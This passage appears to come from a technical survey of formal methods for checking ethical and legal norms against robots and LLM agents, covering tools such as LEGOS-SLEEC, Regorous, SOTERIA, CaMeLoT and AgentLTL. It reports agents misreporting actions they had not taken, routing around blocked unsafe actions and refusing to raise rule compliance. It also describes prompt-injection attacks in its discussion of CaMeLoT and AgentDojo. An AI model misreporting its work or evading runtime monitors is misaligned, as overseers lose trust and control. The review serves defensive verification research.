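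Pairs of rules are easier to understand than a whole set, according to the experts in the study, but some faults involve three rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to signal that it will open the curtains whenever someone asks it to, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Together these rules make the 30-minute rule redundant, although neither does so alone. LEGOS-SLEEC detects this redundancy, which a comparison of pairs would miss.

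The two methods can also disagree about the same pair of rules. When a drone's battery is critical and a person is nearby, one rule requires it to return home and another requires it to sound the alarm. In the tock-CSP version, a rule that is waiting for one response blocks the other events it mentions, so these rules conflict. Under the definitions of Feng and colleagues, the drone can do both at once, so the rules do not conflict. Because of such differences, Feng and colleagues chose not to compare their results numerically with those of the pairwise tool. A designer should find out how a tool interprets rules before changing them to pass its check.

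### What the checks found

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including a drone that treats tree diseases and a triage system for emergency departments. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them. Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the pairwise method on the firefighting drone and on a robot that helps people dress.

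| | LEGOS-SLEEC | Pairwise method |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 9 | 2 |
| Rules | 233 | 38 |
| Conflicts | 20 | 11 |
| Redundancies | 8 | 28 |
| Insufficient rules | 38 | Not covered |
| Over-restriction | 2 | Not covered |
| Running time | Under 50 seconds per system, on a laptop | Up to 38 minutes for the dressing robot, on a large server |

The LEGOS-SLEEC column adds up to 68 faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. Either number is high for rules that a group had already discussed and agreed on. The manual review probably removed the crudest mistakes, since the tool found no rule that could never apply. The remaining faults were hard for a person to see, because each conflict arose only for particular values of two or three measures out of 20 to 33.

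More than half of the faults were gaps, and every system had at least one gap. The tool also flagged six concerns that the drafters rejected after looking at the traces, because they had described the unwanted behaviour too broadly. Some of these decisions took long discussions. For example, one trace led the drafters to discuss whether it is bad if patients can disconnect the sensors that monitor their health, a question no tool could have settled.

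Of the changes the drafters made to repair the faults, 60 percent added rules, 23 percent refined them, 10 percent deleted them and 7 percent merged them. The self-driving car accounts for 20 of the 52 added rules, and its twelve bans on recording suggest that some additions treat a symptom and leave the underlying fault in place. The drafters also co-wrote the paper, though they did not build the tool, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore shows that the tool finds real faults, but not how much the repairs improve the rules.

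In the pairwise study, many faults came from experts working separately. They wrote 13 of the drone's 17 rules, often for the same few functions, which explains its 22 redundancies. The drone ended up with nine rules, and the dressing robot went from 21 to 16. The dressing robot's three conflicts arose mainly because experts wrote the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities, which a shared vocabulary would have prevented.

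The pairwise method becomes much slower as deadlines get longer, because it counts every second and the measures can change at each one. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made all the dressing robot's deadlines four times as long, the analysis of its 21 rules took over five hours. With deadlines eight times as long, it did not finish within six hours. One of the drone's rules has a deadline of 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds. Counting in larger units would help, but the researchers had not yet built that in. They were still developing the method in 2026, when *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) presented it as a tutorial.

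### Why lasting norms make conflicts hard to find

In a simple model, each state has its own list of norms, and a program can find conflicts by checking one state at a time. This check fails when a norm outlasts the state that created it. Suppose the data platform bans all messages during maintenance. Bob opens the X-rays, which creates a duty to notify Amy. He then closes them, and maintenance begins. The list for the maintenance state contains the ban but not Bob's duty, which began two states earlier, so the program misses the conflict.

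*Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (Azzopardi and Pace, 2024) addresses this problem for contracts with continuous time. A timed contract automaton is a diagram of states connected by the parties' actions, with clocks that measure how long ago something happened. Each state has a list of ephemeral norms, which end when the parties leave the state, and a list of persistent norms, which continue until someone fulfils them or their time runs out.

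Their solution is to turn every persistent norm into an ephemeral one. The algorithm copies each state once for every combination of older norms that might still be in force, and adds those norms to the copy's list. A program can then examine each copy separately. The number of copies grows exponentially with the number of norms. If ten norms could each be finished or still in force, one state may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies, and with twenty norms it may need over a million.

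In one example, one party holds a resource and must release it within 15 minutes of another party's request, but must not release it during a high-priority transaction. In the original diagram, the duty applies in the state after the request and the ban applies in the state during the transaction. The new diagram has a copy of the transaction state in which both apply, which reveals the conflict. Adding a rule against starting such a transaction while a request is waiting would remove the conflict.

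Azzopardi and Pace call it a conflict whenever a duty and a ban on the same action are in force together, so this case counts even if the transaction lasts only five minutes and leaves ten for the release. LEGOS-SLEEC reports a conflict only if the bans leave no time to act. Under the broader definition, the party gets a warning to finish the transaction early, but also gets warnings about situations that a careful agent would handle easily.

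The algorithm also has a different weakness from LEGOS-SLEEC. If it finds no conflict, there is none, but a conflict it reports may lie in a state that the parties can never reach. Azzopardi and Pace believe that adding a test for which states are reachable could remove these false alarms. That test is very demanding computationally (PSPACE-complete), and it would have to run on a diagram that is already exponentially larger than the original.

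## Checking an agent's design or plan before it acts

The searches described so far let a solver choose any event that the rules allow. A counterexample from such a search shows that somebody could break the norm, but not that Bob's software would. To check the software itself, a designer adds an agent model, a formal description of what the agent can do, and searches only the traces that the model can produce. The agent complies when every trace in T(A), the set of traces that agent model A can produce, is also in C(N), the set of traces that comply with the norms N. This condition is written T(A) ⊆ C(N).

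Suppose Bob's software opens the X-rays, analyses them for 2 to 15 time steps and then notifies Amy. A trace with a six-step analysis complies with the notification norm, but the design fails the check because a trace with a twelve-step analysis does not. If the designer moves the notification before the analysis, every trace complies. A search without the agent model would still report violations after this change, because it would include traces in which Bob never notifies Amy.

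The designer specifies what the agent does but lets outside conditions vary, such as how long the analysis takes. The check doesn't cover any condition the designer forgets to vary. For example, if every message arrives in the model, the check can't show what happens when the mail server is down.

### Business processes

Researchers on business processes worked on this problem long before language models could act as agents. They model the agent as a flow chart of tasks, with connectors that put tasks in sequence, choose between them or run them in parallel. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2013) gives a small example that starts with task A. The process then performs either C alone, or B followed by D and E in either order. This flow chart has exactly three traces: A C, A B D E and A B E D.

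The modeller also annotates each task with its effects, such as "the customer has an acknowledgement". Governatori's tool, Regorous, generates every trace from the flow chart and replays each one, using the annotations to update the state. If a trace violates an obligation, Regorous also checks whether a penalty or other remedy has compensated for the violation.

A process is fully compliant if all its traces comply and partially compliant if at least one does. A partially compliant process may need only an extra condition at some decision point, while a process with no compliant trace needs different tasks or a different task order.

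Here, a trace ends because the process has ended, unlike a test trace that somebody cut short. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) assumes that every deadline arrives by the time the process ends. If Bob's process ends at step 15 without a notice, he has violated the norm, even with four steps left before the deadline, because the process has no task left that could send one.

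Regorous also distinguishes obligations that an agent can fulfil in advance from those it can't. Australian law requires people to report certain movements of cash before they take place, whereas a telephone company can't acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. An agent can't fulfil the notification norm in advance either. If a drafter misclassified it, last month's notice to Amy would count as notice of today's access.

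Governatori's team tested Regorous in 2012 on the complaints section of a new Australian telecommunications code. They translated the section by hand into 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms. The company that took part had no formal models of its processes, so its staff helped the researchers draw them. Governatori reports that the tool found several places where existing processes broke the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine. The team then revised the processes and added some that the code required, which resulted in six models. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and Regorous checked it in about 40 seconds on a laptop.

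That speed may not carry over to larger processes. Eleven of the decision points have two branches and one has three, which allows up to 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144 combinations of choices even if the process passes each point only once. Each additional two-way choice can double that number.

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved that checking full compliance is coNP-complete even for a single obligation that applies throughout a process without loops, if the obligation can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not". No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, although it is quick to confirm that a given trace violates the obligation. For example, suppose a process has n two-way choices, each of which makes one fact true or false. If the obligation is to make some formula about those facts true by the end, the process fully complies only if the formula is true for all 2ⁿ combinations.

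Obligations about single facts are easier to check, because a program only has to find the tasks that have those facts among their effects. For a set of conditional obligations, *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) gives a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method looks for a trace that violates an obligation, and the process fully complies if there is none.

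### Robot controllers

A flow chart specifies the order of tasks but not their timing, and a robot's norms often depend on minutes or seconds. RoboChart, a diagram notation for robot control software, includes time. A RoboChart model consists of state machines. Each machine is in one state at a time, such as "idle" or "dressing", and moves to another when an event occurs, a condition comes true or enough time has passed. A program translates the model into a timed notation called tock-CSP. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into the same notation.

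The model checker FDR then checks the robot against one rule at a time. Every trace of the robot must match a trace that the rule allows. In both traces, the events that the rule mentions must occur in the same order and at the same times, and measures such as room temperature must have the same readings. Other events don't affect the result. If a robot trace has no match, FDR returns it as a counterexample.

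Getir Yaman and colleagues applied this method to the robot that helps people dress, which also watches for falls and opens the curtains. FDR could check only five of the robot's 16 remaining rules, because the others concerned abilities that the experts had imagined for later versions and that the model lacked. The robot's design satisfied four of the five rules. Checking four rules took 863 seconds on a large server.

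The rule that failed applies when someone gives up on getting dressed. The robot then has two minutes to get the person's agreement to try again. If it doesn't get it, it must call support, provided the person assents to such calls. In FDR's counterexample, the person falls and assents to a call, and the robot starts to call support. Its design requires it to complete the call within 60 seconds. Then the person gives up on getting dressed. The formal rule now forbids completing a call to support until two minutes have passed without an agreement to try again, so the robot cannot satisfy both the rule and its design.

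A domain expert decided that the 60-second limit was too strict and should be relaxed. This remedy is questionable because, on an ordinary reading, a rule about abandoned dressing doesn't forbid a call for help after a fall. The violation arises because the model uses the same event, "support called", for both purposes, and because a tock-CSP rule blocks other events while it waits. Separate events for the two calls would probably have removed the violation without delaying help for someone on the floor. Another rule requires the robot to call support within one minute of a fall, so a slower design might break that rule instead.

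A design that breaks a rule can satisfy it once the rule is revised. FDR found a trace in which the firefighting drone breaks its rule against flying home within five minutes of an alarm, because its battery becomes critical one second after the alarm sounds. When the experts revised their rules to remove conflicts, they limited this rule to times when the battery is charged, and the same design then satisfied it.

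### Norms that an agent cannot follow

Sometimes no redesign will help, because the norms demand more than the agent can do. In 2015, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, showed that not every agent can comply with every set of norms, if compliance means more than stopping in time. An agent complies weakly if every step it takes obeys the norms, even if it shuts down when no such step is left. It complies strongly if it has at least one trace, and every step of every trace obeys the norms. Shutting down to avoid a violation then counts as a violation. (Governatori uses "weak compliance" for something else, a trace in which the agent has made up for every violation.)

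In one example, a robot in a care facility must leave a patient's room as soon as the family enters, and must hold a device as soon as the doctor asks. If the family enters just as the doctor asks, the robot can shut down and still comply weakly, though neither the family nor the doctor would agree that it had done what it should.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues proved two theorems about strong compliance, for agents that perform one action per step:

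- Some agent can strongly comply with a set of norms if and only if the norms are satisfiable, meaning that at least one infinite trace obeys them all.
- A given agent strongly complies if and only if none of its traces reaches a state of conflict.

In a state of conflict, every possible next step breaks a norm. This happens when the norms require an action that the agent cannot perform, require and forbid the same action, or require two actions at once.

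The difference between the theorems matters in practice. Suppose Bob's agent opens a dataset that has eleven controllers. It must then send eleven notices within ten steps, and if it can send only one per step, at least one will be late. The norms are satisfiable, because an agent that never opens this dataset obeys them, but Bob's agent doesn't strongly comply. A designer who checked only whether the norms were consistent would miss this problem.

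Some kinds of norm are safe for any agent. A set that only forbids actions can never cause a conflict, because the agent can always wait. Norms that require one action before another, such as notifying Amy before deleting the X-rays, are also safe, though an agent could comply by never deleting them. Norms that require an action at the next step are safe if the agent can always perform the action when they apply and no two of them ever apply together.

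The agents in this framework choose each step from the current state alone. This takes less computation than looking ahead, but it can lead them into a conflict. Bob's agent would discover the problem with the eleven controllers only after opening the dataset, whereas checking its whole plan could reveal the problem beforehand.

### How SOTERIA checks a plan

Agents built on language models don't come with a flow chart or a state machine, and the same request can lead to different actions each time. A designer can instead have the language model write a plan for each task in a formal notation, so that the plan can be checked before the agent calls any tools.

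Blocking single actions may not be enough, which is one reason to check whole plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one in which a runtime check blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, that study's agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Only one study has found this so far, but the problem seems likely to be general, since an agent stopped late may already have taken steps that leave no safe way to finish.

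*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the plan with a monitor that watches the agent carry out the plan. Preparation takes a few hours for each domain, such as airline bookings. A language model reads the company's policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools, then drafts two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. For example, a payment must be positive, and the tool will return a confirmation number. A policy rule is a formula about the whole sequence of tool calls. People then compare the drafts with the policy clause by clause. This review is needed because, on one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

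One airline policy is that an agent must check that a passenger hasn't already flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. In simplified form, the rule is:

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃d ∈ NoFlown: d ≺ c ∧ booking(d) = booking(c) ∧ result(d) = true

Every cancellation c must have an earlier call d to the tool that checks for flown flights (written d ≺ c). Both calls must be about the same booking, and d must have returned "true", meaning that no flights have been flown.

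The plan itself is a guarded transition system. It has states, and transitions between them that can call a tool. A guard is a condition that must be true before the agent can take a transition. He and colleagues give an example of a faulty plan for cancelling a booking, which in simplified notation is:

```
LOOKUP:       booking = get_booking(id)
              go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = time_since(booking.created)
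              go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24, go to CANCEL
              otherwise, go to NOT_PERMITTED
CANCEL:       cancel_booking(id)
              go to DONE
```

The plan has no step to check whether the passenger has already flown, although it does apply another of the airline's rules, which allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking.

SOTERIA passes the plan to Dafny, a program that tries to prove that code has stated properties. It has to prove three things:

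- Every tool call satisfies the tool's contract.
- The plan never gets stuck. At CHECK_RULES, for example, one of the two guards is true whatever the value of "hours".
- Every path through the plan obeys every policy rule.

For each state, the encoding contains a formula that describes everything that could be true there. At CANCEL, the formula includes the guarantees of the two earlier tools and the condition that "hours" is at most 24. It covers every possible booking, so a proof covers all values as well as all paths. The encoding also includes a log of each tool call's step, inputs and result.

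At the end of each path, Dafny checks this log against the policy rules. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the log contains no cancellation, so the flown-flight rule is satisfied. On the path to DONE, it contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the proof fails and SOTERIA rejects the plan. SOTERIA then reports which rule failed to the language model, which tries again, up to eight times. A correct plan would look up the booking, call the tool, and cancel only if the result was "true". If no plan passes, SOTERIA uses the one for which it proved the most.

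The language model can keep plans short by assembling them from sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. SOTERIA has already verified these sub-plans, and each one serves as a tool with a contract in the new plan. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

The rules can require one call to come before or after another, but they have no operator for the time between calls. They could express Bob's duty to notify Amy after opening her X-rays, but not the limit of ten time steps. SOTERIA also rejects plans with loops.

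### What the monitor and the proof contribute

The plan guides the agent by showing which steps remain, but the agent can still choose other tools. SOTERIA therefore has a monitor that examines each call before it takes effect. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of past calls and blocks the call if the longer record would break a rule. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a booking without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the cancellation and tells the agent to check first.

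Like the governors in electronic institutions, the monitor has nothing to block when a rule requires an action. In one benchmark, an agent that writes a file must then read it back, and the monitor can only check at the end of the task whether it did. The proof establishes beforehand that every successful path through the plan includes reading the file back, which is its clearest advantage over a monitor.

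He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, which has longer tasks such as editing files. Using four language models, they compared SOTERIA with three runtime safeguards and with an agent that had no safeguards. Agents with SOTERIA broke no rules in any task. The best result among the alternatives was 93 percent of tasks without a violation.

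This perfect score follows almost directly from the design, because the monitor blocks calls that would break the same 98 rules the researchers used to measure violations. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The score is good evidence that the monitor works, but not that the rules capture the policies.

Task success is a better test. The table below gives the percentage of tasks each model completed without breaking a rule, first with the best alternative to SOTERIA and then with SOTERIA.

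| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, and the average success rate is 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. Agents do better partly because a plan makes them more decisive. Opus could identify its next action when it had a plan, but without one it handed 23 of the shop's tasks to a human, in one case after making eleven calls to gather information.

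He and colleagues conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful. This is true of their customer-service tasks, but less so of Toolathlon. Opus completed 30.2 percent of the Toolathlon tasks without safeguards, counting those in which it committed violations, and 18.6 percent with SOTERIA. SOTERIA also costs more when it must replan at each turn of a conversation. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents instead of 3.1.

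To separate the effects of the proof and the monitor, the researchers added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Plus proof | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| Plus sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
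| Plus monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

The proof alone made little difference. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed once it had sub-plans, so most of its remaining violations probably came from departing from a good plan. The monitor brought most of the improvement in both success and safety.

These figures don't show how much the proof adds once the monitor is in place, because the researchers did not test the monitor with unverified plans. A comparison with AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, gives some indication. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA succeeded in 50.8 percent of tasks and AgentSpec in 48.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error. SOTERIA had no violations, even with only three attempts at each plan instead of eight, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

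### CaMeLoT

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans before an agent calls any tools, but it uses a model checker. The system extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as a short Python program without receiving any untrusted text. Another, which cannot call tools, extracts information from untrusted text. CaMeL checks its security policies at each tool call, so it may detect a problem only after most of the work is done. It also has no natural way to require that something happen later.

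CaMeLoT translates the Python program into a finite-state machine. It labels each state with the tool that the plan calls there, the tools it has called before, and whether the inputs come from a trusted source. The model checker nuXmv then tests the machine against policies in the temporal logic CTL. Without its time limit, the notification norm would be:

AG(open_dataset ⇒ AF notify_controller)

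AG means "in every state on every path", and AF means "at some point on every path". The policy therefore requires that whenever the agent opens a dataset, it eventually notifies the controller, whichever path it takes.

In one example, a plan reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the model without tools to find a colleague's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. The policy lets the agent send direct messages only to trusted recipients. An attacker could have put a false address in the channel, so CaMeLoT labels the recipient as untrusted. nuXmv returns the path that breaks the policy, and CaMeLoT describes that path to the language model so that the model can repair the plan.

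Nikolaou and colleagues first measured how much of CaMeL's checking could be done in advance. They could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in full. The others depend wholly or partly on information that exists only at runtime, such as who can read a shared file. They then ran both systems on 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. In 59 of the other 75, the two systems made the same decision, passing 42 plans and blocking 17. None of the tasks contained an attack, so the blocked plans were for legitimate requests. Repairing policy violations might have saved some of these plans, but the researchers had switched that feature off for this test.

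A second test used seven policies for an agent that handles computer security alerts. For example, the agent must confirm which computer is affected before isolating it from the network, and must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket. The researchers made seven unsafe versions of a safe plan, each breaking one policy. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose these policies because they go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but does not measure how the two compare on typical policies.

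A plan can obey every security policy and still not do what the user asked, so CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request. The language model fills in one of ten templates, such as "b is allowed only after a", and an ordinary program turns the result into a CTL formula. The model identified exactly the right required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. For each of 20 further cases, the researchers wrote one correct plan and one faulty plan. The extracted formulas passed every correct plan and blocked every faulty one.

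CaMeLoT's model of a plan is simpler than SOTERIA's because it leaves out the conditions on branches and treats each branch as a free choice. Suppose a plan asks for approval if a computer is important, and later isolates the computer under the same condition. In CaMeLoT's model, the plan can skip the approval and still isolate the computer, so CaMeLoT rejects a safe plan. SOTERIA includes the conditions in its proof and should accept the plan. However, CaMeLoT can check plans with loops by letting the model repeat a loop any number of times.

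### When the agent departs from its model

A proof about a flow chart, a state machine or a plan applies to the agent only as far as the agent follows that design or plan. Governatori's guarantee for business processes assumes that software controls the order of the tasks and implements the flow chart faithfully. If employees decide what to do and when, a compliant flow chart only describes how the work should be done. FDR checked a RoboChart model of the dressing robot, but an engineer could still make a mistake in the software that runs on the robot.

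A designer can narrow this gap by having a program carry out the checked plan. CaMeL's interpreter runs the same Python program that CaMeLoT has checked, so the language model cannot skip a step. SOTERIA has a strict mode in which the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. This restriction makes the agent less flexible. If a user asks it to cancel one booking and look up another, but the plan doesn't include the lookup, strict mode blocks the lookup even though it breaks no rule. SOTERIA's usual mode allows it.

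Even an agent that follows its plan exactly depends on its tools. A tool called to cancel a booking might return the booking still active, contrary to the tool's contract. The proof depends on that contract being true, so SOTERIA stops the task when it detects such a result.

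## Testing an agent on simulated runs

Some agents built on language models follow no fixed plan and choose each step only after they have seen the result of the last one. A designer then has no set T(A) to compare with the norms and no plan to prove anything about, but can still sample from T(A) by running the agent itself:

1. Build a simulated setting, with tools that respond like the real ones but have no real effects and, if the task needs one, a simulated user.
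2. Run the agent on many tasks and record each tool call with its inputs and result.
3. Translate the calls into the events that the norms mention.
4. Replay each trace against the formal norms and count the violations.

For the notification norm, a tester could give Bob's software agent a few hundred requests that involve a fake store of X-rays, and let each run continue for more than ten steps after the last access. The traces come from running the agent rather than from events written by hand, so each is one the agent can really produce. However, the sample may miss a violation that a search or a proof would have found.

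### Right answers by the wrong route

Most tests of agents score only whether the agent completed the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examines how the agent completed it, using GPT-5 to judge full transcripts of three models on τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 27 to 78 percent contained a procedural fault, such as an agent claiming to have done something it had not. The definition of a fault was broad enough to include leaving a customer's question unanswered, and a language model can misjudge a transcript.

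Formal norms make verdicts repeatable, but the verdicts still depend on how the drafter interprets the policy. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a program that blocks tool calls that break a shop's rules, including a rule that the customer must confirm changes. If one "yes" covers every change the agent has announced, agents without the program complete 47.1 percent of tasks safely, and the program adds only 0.7 percentage points. If each change needs its own "yes", the program helps much more, because many of the agents without it made a second change on a single confirmation.

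### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check such traces with a version of linear temporal logic. They record each tool call as a name, its inputs, its result and its position in the trace. Formulas can use the usual temporal operators and can also range over values found in the trace. For example, "every number produced is processed" becomes:

∀x ∈ Numbers: CalledWith(tool_b, {i: x})

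The program replaces x with each number in turn and tests the resulting formulas one by one. A tester would have to write a custom condition for the notification norm. The language's ready-made condition WithinSteps(open, notify, 10) looks just like the norm, but it counts tool calls rather than units of time. It also counts only from the first access, so it would not detect a missing notice after Bob's second access.

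The main experiment uses twelve kinds of task, in which the agent must follow a written procedure using tools that do simple arithmetic. In one, the agent calls a tool with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds up the results, counting odd ones double, and stops when the total reaches a target. The tools have names like "tool_a" so the agent can't guess the procedure from them. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. A program first carries out each procedure and derives rules from its trace about which branch to take and which calls to make, in what order, how often and with what inputs. The compliance score is the weighted share of these rules that the agent obeys, with the most weight on order.

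Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times each. They then repeated the test with a program that blocked rule-breaking calls and warned the agent. The program let a blocked call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.

| Model | Compliance score | Calls in the right order | Right answer | Compliance score with warnings | Right answer with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 62.2% | 98.9% | 0.90 | 84.2% |
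| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 68.6% | 43.3% | 0.83 | 40.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 45.0% | 82.8% | 0.89 | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 29.2% | 50.8% | 0.96 | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 15.3% | 94.4% | 0.82 | 71.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 11.1% | 32.5% | 0.72 | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 11.9% | 55.6% | 0.87 | 78.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4 percent of runs but followed the prescribed order in only 15.3 percent, so at least 79 percent of its runs reached the right answer out of order. At least 37 percent of runs by Qwen3.5-397B, the most accurate model, did the same.

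Some of these violations seem to come from agents that send several calls at once instead of waiting for each result. This is harmless in arithmetic, but it would do harm if the first call asked for approval and the second made a payment.

In a second experiment, three models had to find where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. The norm allowed answers to name only files and functions that the agent had seen in a file it opened. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B was right 49.7 percent of the time, but none of its correct answers complied, presumably because it had memorized the projects in training. A stricter prompt instructed the models to admit when they had not found the answer. Compliance rose, but for the two larger models this was mostly because they refused to answer more often, and a refusal complies automatically because it names no files.

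The warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models, but better compliance often came with fewer right answers. Although Elkoussy and Perez report an average gain of about two percentage points in right answers, two models improved a great deal and the other five got worse. In a stricter setting, which ended a run after three violations of the same rule, all seven models gave fewer right answers than they did without enforcement.

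Training on the verdicts worked better. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simpler tasks. Half of the reward depended on the compliance score, a quarter on getting the right answer and a quarter on similarity to the correct trace. On the full benchmark, the model's compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of right answers from 13.4 to 57.2 percent, while the average run fell from about 50 calls to 9. On two kinds of procedure left out of the training, its share of right answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent. Nobody ran the training with each part of the reward alone, so the compliance score's contribution is unknown. A tester who trains an agent this way should also leave some norms out of the training, since a good score on norms the agent trained on is weaker evidence of compliance.

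### What a trace has to record

Testers can also replay traces that others have recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked traces from published benchmarks with MonPoly, a program that tests traces against rules written in a temporal logic with time limits and data. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. Their largest source was AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 runs in which an attack on GPT-4o succeeded, but also 29.3 percent of 123 ordinary runs.

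We can learn almost nothing about the temporal logic from these figures, because none of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval. The rule "No payment without an earlier approval" therefore flagged every payment, as a list of keywords would have. A better parser could not have found any approvals, because the user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, and has no later turn in which to approve anything. In τ-bench, where users speak seven times per run on average, 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal checking depends as much on what the trace records as on what the language can express.

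A more precise rule helped where the traces had enough detail. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general rule about payments with one that flagged only payments to people who were not in the account's earlier records. The share of ordinary runs flagged fell from 44 to 24 percent, while detection fell less, from 79.2 to 70 percent. The percentages for ordinary runs are based on only 25 runs, but across 700 runs with many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

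The precise rule introduced a new weakness, because an attacker who can write into the data may be able to make a stranger look like a known payee. Restricting the rule to results from the agent's own lookups closed this gap in the tests. The original and corrected rules gave identical results on the recorded runs, so only a test that tampered with the records could have revealed which one was sound.

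The researchers propose that every event have twelve fields: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before, the state after, and how trustworthy the source is. The notification norm needs at least the time, the actor, the dataset and the recipient. If a trace records only "message sent", a program can't determine whether Bob wrote to Amy or to Dan. None of the three attack benchmarks in the study records real times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits, such as a rule that accepts consent given 12 hours earlier but rejects consent given 48 hours earlier.

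Translating tool calls into events also caused errors. The program recognised approvals by keywords, and "ack", for "acknowledge", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 percent. On another benchmark, four separate monitors flagged the same 347 of 483 cases. Their agreement makes a bug in the monitors unlikely, but all four used the same translation, so any mistakes in it would have affected them all.

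### Combining place, history and content

Some norms depend on more than the order of tool calls. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent that organises medical evacuations. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may cross the front line, but not with military cargo. In one trace, the agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the line, and amends the cargo list so that its free-text description mentions ammunition. The aircraft then crosses. Each step is allowed by itself. To detect the violation, a program must track the aircraft's position, check that it still has the marking, and interpret the cargo description.

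The researchers therefore check place, history and content separately and combine the verdicts. To check place, they search a single graph of landing zones and computer networks. The same kind of search can find whether a landing zone is too close to a threat and whether a patient's record could reach a forbidden network. They keep this check apart from the temporal logic because no single formula in that logic can express "reachable through any number of links" for networks of every size.

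The researchers wrote nine violating traces for evacuation and nine parallel ones for military supplies. In each set, each check alone missed seven of the nine, the best pair missed three, and all three together missed none. The researchers designed the violations around their own rules, so these results are evidence that the checks complement one another, but they don't show that the checks would catch every violation in practice.

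A generator then produced 400 traces for each setting by varying distances, timings and texts. The full check eventually made no mistakes on them, but the first attempt exposed an error that the handwritten traces had missed. The program looked up permission to open a data channel under the network's name, and permission to send a record under the partner's name. In the handwritten trace nobody had permission, so both lookups correctly failed. The generator also produced 33 legitimate traces in which somebody had permission, and the program refused all of them.

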